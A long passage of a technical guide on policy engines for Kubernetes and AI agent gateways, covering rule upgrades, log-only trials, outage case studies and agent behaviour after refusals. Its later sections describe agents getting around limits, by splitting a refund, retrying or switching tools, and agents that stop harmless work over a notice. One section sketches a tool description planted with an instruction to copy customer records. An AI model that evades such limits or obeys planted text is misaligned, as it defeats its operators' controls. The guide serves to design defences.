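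With the labels above, Kubernetes 1.34 still admits a new Pod that uses `host`, but warns the Pod's author. If the second label were set to `latest`, Kubernetes would reject the Pod after the upgrade, even though nobody had edited a label. Pinning gives the team time to fix its Pods, but the team doesn't get the new protection until it raises the pinned version.

### Rego's change of syntax

Open Policy Agent 1.0, released in December 2024, changed the project's rule language, Rego. The project explained in *OPA 1.0 is coming. Here's what you need to know* that old features took a lot of work to maintain and made Rego harder to learn. For example, `a.b { true }` used to add the entry `b` to a set, but with one more dot, `a.b.c { true }` created an object in which `c` was true. Rego now requires `if` before the body of a rule and `contains` for rules that build a set.

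The developers made `a.b { true }` an error rather than keeping the old form and giving it the new meaning. Open Policy Agent's *Upgrading to v1.0* calls this "preferable to changing the semantics of existing rules". An error stops the upgrade until somebody fixes the rule, whereas a silent change of meaning could let the wrong requests through.

The refund rule needs `allow if {` instead of `allow {`. `opa check --v0-v1` finds rules that need changes, and `opa fmt --write --v0-v1` rewrites them. Teams could also prepare early because the new keywords had been optional for three years.

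A company with many engines can't upgrade them all at once. The project advises upgrading the systems that package the rules first, then the engines that load them. Newer packaging systems record the Rego version in each package, so a 1.0 engine can parse it correctly. Engines that receive older packages can run with the option `--v0-compatible`. OSDU's *OPA upgrade guide*, written for users of an energy-industry data platform, recommends backing up the rules and upgrading the rules and the server in separate steps. Separate steps also make it easier to find the cause if something breaks.

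A later release, 1.17, corrected the meaning of `not`. The problem affects rules like this one:

```rego
deny if not is_manager(lower(input.approver))
```

This rule does not refuse a request that names no approver, though most readers would expect it to. Rego looks up `input.approver` before it applies `not`, and if the field is missing, the rule fails to match. Open Policy Agent's correction is optional and applies only to files that import `future.keywords.not`, so existing rules keep their old behaviour, including the ones that contain this mistake.

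### From Git to the engine

Many teams keep their rules in Git, which records who changed what and when. After review and testing, `opa build` packs the rules and their data into a compressed file called a bundle. Policy engines download the bundle from a server and can load it without restarting. In the example configuration from Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, they check for a new one every 10 to 20 seconds.

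Each bundle can include a manifest:

```json
{
  "revision": "7864d60dd78d748dbce54b569e939f5b0dc07486",
  "roots": ["refunds", "limits"],
  "rego_version": 1
}
```

Here `revision` identifies the Git commit that produced the bundle, and `roots` lists the rules and data that the bundle controls. The refund rule and its limit are in the same bundle, so they arrive together. If they came from separate bundles, either could load first, and a new rule might briefly use an old limit.

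The build system can also sign the bundle. The signature covers a list of the files and a hash, or digital fingerprint, of each one. The engine checks the signature using a public key that an administrator installed separately. If the check fails, the engine keeps its existing rules and reports an error. Signing protects only engines configured to require signatures, because the others accept unsigned bundles.

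To undo a bad change, the team can publish the previous bundle again. Open Policy Agent doesn't use the signing time when it checks a signature, so the old bundle's signature is still valid. But an attacker who controls the bundle server could also republish an old bundle to restore a permissive rule the company had withdrawn. Rollback also restores only what the bundle contains. If the refund tool has since switched to cents and the team has raised the limit from 500 to 50000 to match, restoring the old bundle sets the limit to 500 cents.

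Engines load a new bundle at slightly different times, and an engine that can't reach the server may run old rules for days. An agent that retries a refused refund could reach an outdated engine and succeed. Monitoring software can detect this by comparing the revision each engine reports. *package bundle*, the reference for this part of Open Policy Agent's code, also lists fields for the times of the last successful download and the last successful activation. If the download is later than the activation, the engine probably received a bundle that it couldn't load. Kubernetes provides configuration hashes for a similar comparison of admission rules stored on disk. Recording the revision with each decision also makes it possible to see later which rules applied.

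### The Google Cloud outage of June 12, 2025

Distributing rules quickly also spreads mistakes quickly. Google's Service Control checks whether each request to a Google API is authorized and within its quota. Each region runs its own copy with its own database, and Google replicates policy data between those databases almost instantly.

Google's incident report, republished in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), traces the outage to a quota check that Google added to Service Control two weeks earlier, on May 29, and released region by region. The release caused no trouble because the faulty code ran only after a certain kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. The code couldn't handle missing values and had no feature flag, a switch that would have let Google try the check on a few internal projects first.

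At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy change containing blank fields entered the database and replicated to every region within seconds. In each region, Service Control read the blank fields and crashed, then restarted and crashed again.

Google's engineers started investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new code had a "red button" for turning it off, which the engineers had ready about 25 minutes after the outage began and finished rolling out within 40 minutes. Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, a large region in Iowa, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Services usually prevent this by making each copy wait a random and increasing time between attempts, but Service Control didn't. The engineers had to slow the restarts and redirect some traffic, and the region took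 up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

The outage affected dozens of Google Cloud products, as well as Gmail, Google Drive, and outside services such as Spotify. Google's status page was down too, so its first public notice came about an hour after the crashes began. Some customers also ran their monitoring on Google Cloud, so it failed too.

Outsiders could mistake a broken check for a refusal. ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025) recorded timeouts and server errors from Fitbit, but steady "Unauthorized" responses from Spotify. ThousandEyes infers that some copies of Service Control treated the blank fields as missing permission. An agent that received this response might ask a manager for an approval that wouldn't help.

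The region-by-region release gave no protection because the policy data that triggered the fault went everywhere at once. Cloudflare's faulty firewall rule in 2019 also went worldwide at once. Google promised to spread policy data gradually, with time to detect problems, and to put changes to critical programs behind feature flags that are off by default. It also promised to make Service Control fail open when a check breaks. Failing open is reasonable for a quota check, but a refund limit check should fail closed.

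For a company with its own policy engines, the equivalent is to send each new bundle to a small group of engines first, even if only the data has changed. An automated test should also reject a bundle with a blank or negative refund limit.

In a smaller Google outage on February 27, 2026, a configuration change to the safety filter shared by all Gemini models activated code that failed on certain requests, according to Google Cloud. Vertex AI customers received more errors than usual for 1 hour and 58 minutes, until engineers reversed the change. Google said it would add mandatory validation to its rollout process.

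### Tools that someone else can change

The Kubernetes project announces its API changes, but a company whose agent uses another firm's MCP server may get no warning when a tool changes. AgentCore's Cedar schema comes from the gateway's list of tools, so a change to that list can affect every rule.

AWS's *MCP servers targets* describes three ways for a gateway to obtain an MCP server's tool definitions. By default, the gateway copies them when an administrator adds or updates the server, or requests a synchronization. In dynamic mode, it fetches them from the server as clients need them. An administrator can also supply a fixed copy, which stays in place until somebody removes or replaces it.

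Software teams already manage similar changes in outside libraries by pinning versions and reviewing each update. A company can treat tool definitions the same way by keeping a copy in Git, then reviewing each change and rerunning the rule tests before accepting it. For a tool that moves money, a fixed copy is safer than dynamic mode.

The review should include the text descriptions, because the model reads them when it chooses a tool. A third party could add an instruction to a description telling the model to put the customer's full record in an existing `notes` field. The argument names and types would stay the same, so a schema check would pass. A fixed copy of the definition would keep that instruction away from the model, but it can't stop the tool's owner from switching the tool from dollars to cents without changing the definition. Only a contract with the owner, or regular test calls,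 would prevent or catch that.

### Rules that depend on the tool list

Default deny blocks most new tools until a rule permits them. If the server adds a `delete_customer` tool, the gateway refuses calls to it unless an existing `permit` covers all tools. Renaming a tool is riskier. If `process_refund` becomes `issue_refund`, a `forbid` on the old name no longer applies, and a broad `permit` would let the renamed tool through.

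Rules about earlier events also depend on what tools return. For example, AWS's rule against transfers to invented accounts checks for the destination account in the `accountId` field of the lookup's output. If that field's name changes, the old rule can't match new lookups, and the gateway refuses every transfer that depends on them.

According to AWS's *update_policy*, AgentCore validates a rule against the current schema when somebody updates it. A team should run the same validation whenever the tools change, even if the rules haven't. Infrastructure teams likewise routinely test their webhooks before a Kubernetes upgrade.

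### Model upgrades

A new model may make different tool calls for the same request. Suppose the old model stopped when the gateway refused a $600 refund, but the new one splits it into two refunds of $300. The rule, data, engine, language and schema are the same, and the engine applies the rule correctly to every call, but the customer now receives $600.

This problem has no established answer. Keeping the old model only postpones it, because providers eventually retire their models. A team can run both models on the same tasks in a test environment and compare how often they call each tool and what the gateway refuses. That would probably reveal a common change in behaviour, such as splitting refunds, but could easily miss a rare one.

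### Rule changes during a long task

An agent may work on one task for hours, and the rules can change before it finishes. The simplest approach for rules that consider only the current request is to apply the new version starting with the next call. Rules about earlier events are harder to change, because the engine recorded those events under the old rules.

AWS handles this by ending the session. After somebody adds or updates a temporal rule, the next request in an open session fails with HTTP status 409, "Conflict", and the agent's software must start a new session with an empty history. AWS's documentation describes this behavior only for temporal rules, but HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), a repost of an AWS article, says that any change to the engine's rules ends existing sessions. A team should find out which applies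 before editing rules during working hours.

If the history is empty, a `permit` rule that requires an earlier approval won't allow the action until somebody approves it again, which is inconvenient but safe. But a `forbid` rule against a second refund within 24 hours won't work without a record of the first, so the agent could refund order 12345 again.

The alternative is to let open sessions finish under the old rules. This would suit a routine change but not an urgent one, such as the fraud team's block on order 12345, which must take effect immediately. Kubernetes offers little guidance here because its admission rules rarely depend on earlier requests.

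No standard practice has emerged for agents yet. Until one does, a company can apply urgent blocks immediately and make other changes when few tasks are running. When the agent's software receives a 409 (Conflict) error, it should repeat lookups and request approvals again, but it should check the payment system's records before repeating a payment.

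## Moving a rule from observation to enforcement

A team can load a new rule into its policy engines within seconds without enforcing it immediately. Infrastructure teams usually start a rule in log-only mode, which records what the rule would have refused, and enforce it once the records show nothing unexpected. This tries the rule on real requests, including ones that nobody thought to test. The trial is riskier than it looks, however, because a log-only rule still runs on production machines.

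### Log, warn, refuse

Gatekeeper and the built-in Kubernetes policies both offer three stages. Gatekeeper sets the stage with the `enforcementAction` field, and the built-in policies set it with `validationActions` in the binding.

| Stage | Gatekeeper | Built-in policy | What Bob notices when his Pod breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log only | `dryrun` | `Audit` | Nothing |
| Warn | `warn` | `Warn` | Kubernetes accepts the Pod and shows him a warning |
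| Refuse | `deny` | `Deny` | Kubernetes rejects the Pod |

The log-only settings detect different violations. `Audit` adds a note to the audit record of each request that breaks the rule, so it misses objects that nobody changes. Gatekeeper also scans what the cluster already contains. In an example from Gatekeeper's *Handling Constraint Violations*, a trial rule requiring a certain label on every namespace finds two without it, one of which is Gatekeeper's own. Gatekeeper's default is `deny`, so a team that forgets to select the log-only setting starts enforcing the rule at once.

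With a warning, Bob learns what to fix while his Pod still runs. A warning is less useful in a deployment pipeline, which may print it in a log that nobody reads. Kubernetes therefore lets a binding combine `Warn` with `Audit`, so the rule's owners also have a record.

A rule can be enforced at one checkpoint while it only warns at another. Gatekeeper's documentation suggests using `deny` when testing files before deployment and `warn` at admission, so that a faulty rule holds up a code change but not a release. For rules that are slow because they look up outside data, it suggests skipping the admission check and relying on the scan of stored objects.

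### Starting with one test namespace

Kubernetes recommends introducing a webhook in one test namespace, with `failurePolicy` set to `Ignore`, and watching for problems before adding other namespaces. If the webhook receives requests it shouldn't, the team pauses the rollout and narrows the webhook's scope. This advice is for mutating webhooks, but it suits validating rules too.

With a built-in policy, a team can enforce a rule in test namespaces and only observe it elsewhere. For the rule against privileged containers, this takes two bindings:

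```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: "no-privileged-test"
spec:
  policyName: "no-privileged.example.com"
  validationActions: [Deny]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchLabels:
        environment: test
---
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicyBinding
metadata:
  name: "no-privileged-elsewhere"
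spec:
  policyName: "no-privileged.example.com"
  validationActions: [Warn, Audit]
  matchResources:
    namespaceSelector:
      matchExpressions:
      - key: environment
        operator: NotIn
        values: ["test"]
```

The `NotIn` selector also covers namespaces that have no `environment` label.

The `Ignore` setting matters even if every rule is in log-only mode, because Gatekeeper's `dryrun` changes the webhook's response, but the API server still has to wait for it. The Jetstack outage could therefore have happened with all of its rules in that mode.

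Teams sometimes move a rule from enforcement back to observation. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends switching from `deny` to `warn` or `dryrun` during migrations such as platform upgrades. This prevents the rule from blocking the upgrade, but leaves the cluster without that protection until somebody switches the rule back.

### The Cloudflare outage of July 2, 2019

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its web application firewall checks visitors' requests against thousands of rules and blocks likely attacks. Graham-Cumming (2019), then the company's chief technology officer, explains in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* how one rule, set to log matching requests without blocking them, took down most of that network.

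The new rule looked for cross-site scripting, an attack that plants a script in a web page so that other visitors' browsers run it. Cloudflare released the rule in "simulate" mode, its name for log-only mode, so that it wouldn't block anything. But the firewall still had to check real traffic against the rule, which contained a regular expression (a pattern for searching text) that could use enormous amounts of processor time.

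The slow part of the pattern works like `.*.*=.*`, which matches two stretches of any text, an equals sign, and then any text. The software tries different ways of dividing the text between the first two stretches, backing up each time one fails. Matching `x=x` takes 23 steps, and matching `x=` followed by 20 x's takes 555.

An engineer merged the approved rule at 13:31 UTC. It passed the automated tests, and Cloudflare began releasing it at 13:42. The company's distribution system delivers 99% of changes to every machine within 2.29 seconds, so the rule was soon running worldwide. Processors handling web traffic reached nearly 100% use, visitors received error pages, and Cloudflare lost 80% of its traffic.

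The first alert came three minutes after the release. Some engineers suspected a new kind of attack, and the team didn't identify the firewall as the cause until 14:00. Two minutes later they proposed switching it off worldwide, but they couldn't log in to the control panel because their login service depended on the failing network. Some had also lost access because a security feature disables rarely used accounts. They got in through a bypass they had rarely practised, switched off the firewall at 14:07, and had traffic back to normal by 14:09, 27 minutes after the release. They turned the firewall back on at 14:52, after testing the fix in one city.

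The tests had checked whether the firewall correctly blocked or allowed a large collection of requests, but they hadn't measured processor use. Timing the tests wouldn't have helped much, because the faulty rule didn't make them run any longer, presumably since no test request triggered its worst behaviour. A safeguard against patterns that use too much processor time would have limited the damage, but Cloudflare had removed it by mistake weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

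Cloudflare released its software in stages that could take days. New code went first to a location that only employees used, then to a small group of non-paying customers, then to three test locations with all kinds of customers, and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages because the company sometimes had to block a new attack within minutes. It had handled 476 requests to change the rules in the previous 60 days. This rule wasn't urgent and wouldn't block anything, but the procedure let it go worldwide immediately.

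Graham-Cumming lists eleven contributing causes, including a rollback plan that required building the whole firewall twice. Cloudflare restored the missing safeguard and inspected all 3,868 of its managed rules for similar patterns. It also promised to:

- measure each rule's performance during testing
- change to regular-expression software with guaranteed limits on running time
- release rules in stages, except in response to active attacks

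The exception is hard to avoid. *Contributors, mitigators & risks*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about the outage, points out that Cloudflare can make fewer instant worldwide changes but can't eliminate them. It also describes a simulation in production as a change that carries risk like any other.

### The Cloudflare outage of December 5, 2025

Six years later, Cloudflare was rushing to protect customers from a serious flaw in React, a popular framework for building websites. The firewall had to examine longer requests, so the company began a gradual rollout that raised the amount of each request kept in memory from 128 KB to 1 MB. According to Cloudflare (2025), engineers then noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool, so the engineers turned it off using a configuration system that reaches every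 server within seconds.

Cloudflare used the tool to evaluate new rules inside the live firewall before offering them to customers. The engineers followed the standard procedure and turned the tool off with a kill switch, which they had used successfully in earlier incidents. But nobody had ever used the switch on a rule whose action was to run another set of rules. The firewall correctly skipped the test rules, but a bug that had been in the code for years made it try to read their results anyway. It found none and returned an error to the visitor.

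The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers responsible for about 28% of Cloudflare's HTTP traffic. Those customers used both an older version of Cloudflare's software and its managed firewall rules. The error didn't occur in the newer version, which is written in Rust.

Cloudflare had applied the lesson of 2019 to software, but *Code Orange* (2025), the recovery plan it published two weeks after the December outage, acknowledges that the company didn't release configuration changes in stages. The 2019 promise covered releasing firewall rules, whereas in December the engineers were switching rules off. A configuration change had also caused an outage of more than two hours on November 18, and the repairs that followed weren't finished by December. As in 2019, security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed during both 2025 outages.

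Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) points out that no company can treat every change as dangerous, and suggests that the engineers probably considered the change routine. This is a reason to make staged release the default, since it then doesn't depend on anyone's guess about the risk. Cloudflare concluded that it rarely needs to change configuration instantly.

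In May 2026, Cloudflare reported that it had finished the recovery plan. The company says that "in most cases" a new system called Snapstone now releases configuration gradually, monitors the effects and reverses harmful changes automatically. It also built backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 people. But in February, an attempt under the same programme to automate removing customers' internet addresses from a service had triggered another outage, according to Cloudflare (2026).

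Before relying on a kill switch to disable rules, teams that run agent gateways should try it in a test environment on every type of rule they use.

### Log-only rules in AgentCore

AgentCore has no warning stage, but a team can put a whole policy engine in log-only mode, or a single rule while the others stay active. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* says the engine's setting takes precedence, so the gateway enforces none of the rules in a log-only engine, even those marked active.

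The engine decides each tool call using only the active rules. It then reports several measurements for the log-only rules. `LogOnlyMatches` counts the requests that a log-only rule matched. `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` is more useful because it counts the requests whose decision would have changed if the rule had been active. If a log-only `forbid` rule matches 40 calls that the active rules already refuse, it has 40 matches and no decision flips.

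AWS treats a sustained count of zero as the sign that activating a rule won't block current traffic. The necessary observation period depends on the number of calls. If a rule changes no decisions in 3,000 independent calls, it could still affect up to about one call in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Calls within one conversation aren't independent, so the uncertainty is larger. The team should also check `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, which reports evaluations that didn't finish, because a missing result can look like a zero.

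AWS guarantees that a log-only rule never changes a decision, but not that it won't slow the agent down. The gateway evaluates log-only rules before it returns the tool's response, so a slow rule could delay the agent, especially one that has to wait for another service to scan text. Cloudflare's experience suggests watching response times as closely as the counts.

Activating a rule or returning it to log-only mode takes one command. Either change takes effect within a few seconds for every caller the rule covers, much as policy data did at Google Cloud in June 2025. A team that wants to enforce a rule in stages has to arrange that itself.

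### A refund with two rules on trial

Each count compares the active rules with the active rules plus one log-only rule. The engine doesn't evaluate log-only rules together, so the counts can be misleading.

Suppose the only active rule permits refunds under $500, and two more rules are in log-only mode. One is the fraud team's `forbid` on order 12345. The other is a `permit` that lets supervisors refund up to $1,000. A supervisor asks the agent to refund $600 on order 12345, and the gateway refuses because no active rule permits it.

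| Rules in force | Decision | Changed decisions recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Active rule only | DENY | |
| Active rule and fraud block | DENY | 0 for the fraud block |
| Active rule and supervisor permit | ALLOW | 1 for the supervisor permit |
| All three | DENY | Not calculated |

If the team activates both rules, the gateway still refuses this refund, because the supervisor permit would allow it but the fraud block would stop it. Observed separately, the permit appears to allow one more refund and the fraud block appears to have no effect. Each count therefore holds only for the rules that are active now. A team should activate rules one at a time, with a new observation period after each, or replay recorded requests against the whole proposed set.

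Adding up the counts from separate rules can also overstate how many actions they would block. If two log-only `forbid` rules match the same permitted $400 refund, each records a changed decision, but enforcing both would stop only one refund.

Tightening an existing limit is easy to get wrong. Suppose the company wants to lower its refund limit from $500 to $300 and puts a new `permit` for refunds under $300 in log-only mode. The log will never show a changed decision, because the active rule already permits those refunds. To see which refunds the lower limit would stop, the team has to test a `forbid` on refunds of $300 or more in log-only mode.

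Istio, which controls traffic between programs in a cluster, gives users less help with such combinations than AgentCore, which at least combines each trial rule with the active ones. Istio's trial mode evaluates allow rules and deny rules separately and reports a result for each. According to Istio's documentation, users should consider both results, because one rule may allow a request that another denies.

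### Choosing a score threshold

Rules that test the score from an AWS guardrail need a threshold as well as a trial. AgentCore has supported them since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A `forbid` rule might contain this condition:

```
BedrockGuardrails::ContentFilter(
  ["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.body]
)["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore.greaterThan(decimal("0.7"))
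```

The guardrail scores the text for violent content, and the rule refuses the call if the score is above 0.7. Lowering the threshold makes the rule refuse more harmless messages, and raising it lets more harmful ones through.

AWS recommends starting in log-only mode with a reasonable guess for the threshold, such as 0.7, and collecting scores for days or weeks. People then label a sample of the messages as harmless or harmful. If the team has no labelled messages, AWS suggests sampling from high scores (0.8 to 1.0), low scores (0 to 0.2) and the uncertain middle (0.4 to 0.7). The team can then compare thresholds, update the rule and activate it.

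AWS says in one place that the score measurement covers every request, and in another that it covers requests the rule matched. If only matches produce scores, a trial with a threshold of 0.7 won't record any scores below 0.7, including those of the messages the rule missed. A team should check which scores arrive and, if those below the threshold are missing, run the trial with a threshold near zero.

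The comparison uses two figures. Precision is the share of refused messages that were really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the rule refused. Here is an invented example with 1,000 labelled messages, 40 of them harmful:

| Threshold | Harmful messages refused | Harmless messages refused | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 38 | 60 | 39% | 95% |
| 0.65 | 34 | 17 | 67% | 85% |
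| 0.80 | 24 | 3 | 89% | 60% |

The best threshold depends on the tool. A company might choose 0.50 for emails to the public and 0.80 for internal notes, where wrongly blocking a note wastes an employee's time and letting a bad one through does little harm.

Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. In the example they make up 4% of the sample, but in real traffic they might be one in 1,000. At that rate, with a threshold of 0.65, the rule would refuse about 85 harmful messages and 1,770 harmless ones out of every 100,000, so fewer than one refusal in 20 would be correct. A team that deliberately adds harmful messages to its sample has to correct for their higher share before predicting how many people the rule will inconvenience.

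Logged traffic is also a limited guide to attacks, because it may contain none and because an attacker whose message is refused can reword it until its score drops.

### What the agent would have done next

Log-only mode works well for Pods because a Pod description is complete when it arrives. If a rule in this mode flags a developer's Pod, the team knows what Kubernetes would have rejected had the rule been enforced. The developer would probably then have corrected the file and resubmitted it.

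With an agent, the trial reliably shows only the first call that the rule would have stopped. In log-only mode that call goes ahead, and the model chooses its next action based on the result. If the gateway had refused the call, the model might have done something else. After a refused $600 refund, it could explain the limit to the customer, ask a supervisor, try again, or send two refunds of $300. The log contains none of these responses because the $600 refund succeeded.

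The count of changed decisions can therefore be too high or too low. An agent that sends 30 emails in one conversation may produce 30 changed decisions, although it might have stopped after one real refusal. Another agent may produce one changed decision but would have retried 30 times after a real refusal. Counting the conversations with at least one changed decision gives a better estimate of how many customers the rule would affect, but it doesn't show what would happen to them.

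Stateful rules make the problem worse, because the session history that AWS records during a log-only trial still contains calls the rule would have refused if enforced. Suppose a rule forbids refunding an order within an hour of its last completed refund, and the agent refunds the same order at 9:00, 9:40 and 10:20. In the trial, the 9:40 refund is flagged but goes through, so the 10:20 refund is also flagged because only 40 minutes have passed. With the rule enforced, the gateway would have refused the 9:40 refund and allowed the 10:20 one, since the last completed refund would have been 80 minutes old.

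A trial of a `permit` can instead fail because AgentCore hides tools that the active rules always deny. A log-only `permit` for such a tool would probably record no matches, even if the tool would be useful.

To find out how the agent reacts, the team has to let the gateway refuse calls, and it can start in a test environment with no real customers. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes several tools that could help, including automatic scoring of whether an agent completed its task, users simulated by language models, and A/B tests, which compare two versions on similar traffic. AWS presents its A/B tests as a way to improve prompts and tool descriptions, so a team would have to adapt them to compare rules, for example by using two gateways that differ in one rule.

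The next step is a small group of real users, as in Cloudflare's staged releases. A tag from the user's login token can define the group, much as a label selects a test namespace. This rule tries the $300 limit on users whose token includes them in the trial:

```
forbid(
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTarget___process_refund",
  resource
)
when {
  principal.hasTag("refundTrial") &&
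  principal.getTag("refundTrial") == "yes" &&
  context.input.amount >= 300
};
```

A second copy of the rule, without the tag conditions, can stay in log-only mode for everyone else. Employees are a sensible first group, followed by a random share of customers. Volunteers would make the comparison less reliable because they may differ from other users.

The team should compare completed tasks, repeated calls, requests for human help and the total amount refunded. The total matters because an agent could get around the limit by splitting a refund, without changing the number of completed tasks. The team needs about 1,100 conversations with the rule and 1,100 without it to have a good chance of detecting a small effect, such as a fall in the share of tasks completed from 80% to 75%. A serious failure, such as an agent that keeps finding ways around the limit, may show up in the first few dozen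 conversations.

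## What happens after a denial, including exceptions and human approval

A log-only trial can't show how an agent reacts to a refusal, so rule writers have to plan for that reaction. Kubernetes teams have an easier job because most of the requests their rules refuse come from people or simple programs.

### Controllers, people and agents

Bob usually creates Pods by submitting a Deployment, an object that describes a Pod and how many copies he wants. A controller, a program that is part of Kubernetes, then creates the copies. Suppose his Deployment describes a privileged container. The rule against privileged containers checks only Pods, so the API server accepts the Deployment and then rejects each Pod that the controller submits. The controller can't act on the rule's message, so it keeps submitting the same Pod, with longer waits between attempts. Bob sees only that the Deployment has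 no running Pods until he finds the message in the cluster's events. He then corrects the file or asks for an exception.

An agent can use the denial message, as Bob can, but it acts within seconds and often with nobody watching. It may correct the call, ask the user or stop. Unlike the controller, it may also try to get the same result with a different tool.

### The Decision Gate experiments

*Think Before You Act* (2026) tests a "decision gate" called JevAct, which checks an agent's proposed changes to data and returns feedback if it finds a problem. Claude Opus 4.6 writes the checks for each tool in advance, based on a written policy. The checks consist of Python code that tests facts in the records, such as the hours since a booking, and yes/no questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the cancellation. A separate model, Kev, estimates the probability that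 the answer to each question is "yes". The gate counts the answer as "no" only if that probability is 5% or less.

When a check fails, the gate discards the call. The agent receives a list of the violations and failed questions, with an instruction to correct the call, ask the customer for missing information, or explain why it can't fulfil the request. It may also resubmit the call if it believes the call was right. After a second failure, the feedback directs it to reply to the customer instead. If the agent proposes a third call anyway, the gate runs it without a check, so that a faulty check can't block the agent forever. This is reasonable for catching honest mistakes, but it would make a refund limit useless, because the agent could exceed the limit on its third attempt.

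With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the gate raised success on 50 airline tasks from 50% to 72% in a single trial. The Python checks alone reached 68%. Telling the agent to reconsider every change once, whether or not anything was wrong, left success at 50%, so its improvement seems to have depended on specific feedback. Another model, gpt-oss-120b, improved as much with a blanket instruction to reconsider as with the full gate.

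In the main comparison, each model attempted every task three times. The share of airline tasks solved all three times rose for four of six models and fell for two. On telecom tasks it rose for all eight models, by an average of 16.9 percentage points. The telecom gate also stops agents from giving up before they have tried every troubleshooting step, which may account for much of that gain. The gain disappeared when a different model played the customer.

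The paper doesn't count the policy violations that remained. In a separate test on 260 recorded airline calls, Kev's questions caught 32 of 101 incorrect calls and wrongly flagged 2 of 159 correct ones. Of the incorrect calls, 42 failed none of the prepared questions, because those questions covered the airline's policy better than the customer's request. The gate helped some agents finish their work, but these results are weak evidence that it would enforce a policy.

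### Wording a refusal

*LEANGUARD* compares bare refusals with refusals that include feedback across five models. With feedback, the number of blocked calls fell from 983 to 719, mainly because agents repeated themselves less. The share of refused actions that agents later completed properly, for example by first obtaining the customer's confirmation, rose from 5.5% to 9.1%. Task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, which could be chance. The low share of actions later completed isn't necessarily a failure, since agents shouldn't complete some of them.

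For a $600 refund, a useful refusal might look like this:

```json
{
  "decision": "deny",
  "rule": "refund-limit",
  "retry": false,
  "reason": "Refunds of $500 or more need a supervisor. Ask for approval, or tell the customer that a person will decide. Do not split the refund."
}
```

The `retry` field shows whether the action was refused or timed out. The reason gives a permitted next step and rules out an obvious workaround for the limit.

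A denial message can give too much detail. If the fraud team's block on order 12345 returned "under investigation for fraud", the agent might repeat that to the customer. The team can give the model a neutral reason and keep the real one in the log.

Some products add a general instruction to every refusal. In Claude Code's auto mode, where a model reviews proposed actions, the instruction is to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In *Agentao*, Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026) describe a similar message in their software for running agents. Neither source tests how much the instruction helps.

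Small differences in wording can greatly change how a model responds to a failed call. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) studied what models do after a tool call times out. A safe retry reuses the original call's idempotency key, an identifier that lets the tool recognize a repeated request and avoid, for example, paying twice. The prompts also contained an extra key. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the correct key in 10 of 40 decisions when the extra key was labeled "Candidate recovery key", and in 39 of 40 when it was labeled "Alternative key string". Two related models, Sol and Terra, chose correctly every time. A team should therefore test its refusal messages on the model it uses, and leave idempotency keys to ordinary software where it can.

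### When the agent tries something else

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes some cases in which the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Rule authors should expect this. If a company doesn't want customer records to leave its network, its rule has to cover every tool that can send data out. A rule on the email tool alone isn't enough, because the agent may also have a browser and a shell.

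A limit on refusals helps with agents that keep trying after a denial. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code's auto mode hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if nobody is there to ask. A gateway could do the same, counting refusals across all tools so that switching tools doesn't reset the count. But an agent that finds an unguarded route on its second try never reaches the limit.

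Agents sometimes stop when they could continue. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) asked agents to check the free disk space on a server that displayed a notice denying them access. The login and the commands worked, so the notice was the only obstacle. Claude Code agents stopped even when their prompt claimed that the owner had authorized the check, because they treated the notice as more authoritative. The task was harmless and gave them little reason to press on, so the result doesn't show what they would do when a refusal blocks a difficult goal. An attacker could also post a false notice to stop an agent's legitimate work.

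*AC4A* (2026), an access control system for agents, lets the user choose the response to a refusal in advance:

| Setting | What happens after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Ask | The agent asks the user for the missing permission |
| Skip | The agent suggests a way to do without it, or asks how to proceed |
| Infer | A model drafts the permission, and the user decides whether to grant it |
| YOLO | A model drafts the permission and the system grants it |

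*AC4A* considers the first two settings safest when people write the permissions, because prompt injection could mislead the model that drafts them. Under the YOLO setting, a refusal does little to stop the agent.

### Correcting a request instead of refusing it

Kubernetes can avoid some refusals by mutating a request to satisfy the rules. CNCF gives a Kyverno rule that adds `runAsNonRoot: true` to any Pod that lacks it, which stops containers from running as the root user. Bob doesn't have to know about the setting or resubmit his file. If he wrote `false`, the rule keeps his value, so a cluster that bars root containers still needs a validating rule.

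A silent correction can also cause confusion. If Bob's container runs as root by default, Kubernetes will accept the corrected Pod but then refuse to start the container because of a setting that isn't in his file.

Mutating webhooks run in no guaranteed order, and the API server may call one again after another has changed the object. Each webhook therefore has to be idempotent, meaning that running it again on its own output changes nothing. In an idempotent example from Kubernetes, a webhook adds a helper container called `foo-sidecar` if the Pod doesn't already have one. If the webhook instead put the current time in the container's name, it could add a new helper on every run. Another faulty webhook rejects any Pod with an `env` label and adds `env: prod` to the rest, so on a second run it rejects its own output. The webhooks also have to be idempotent as a group, or two of them may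 keep undoing each other's changes.

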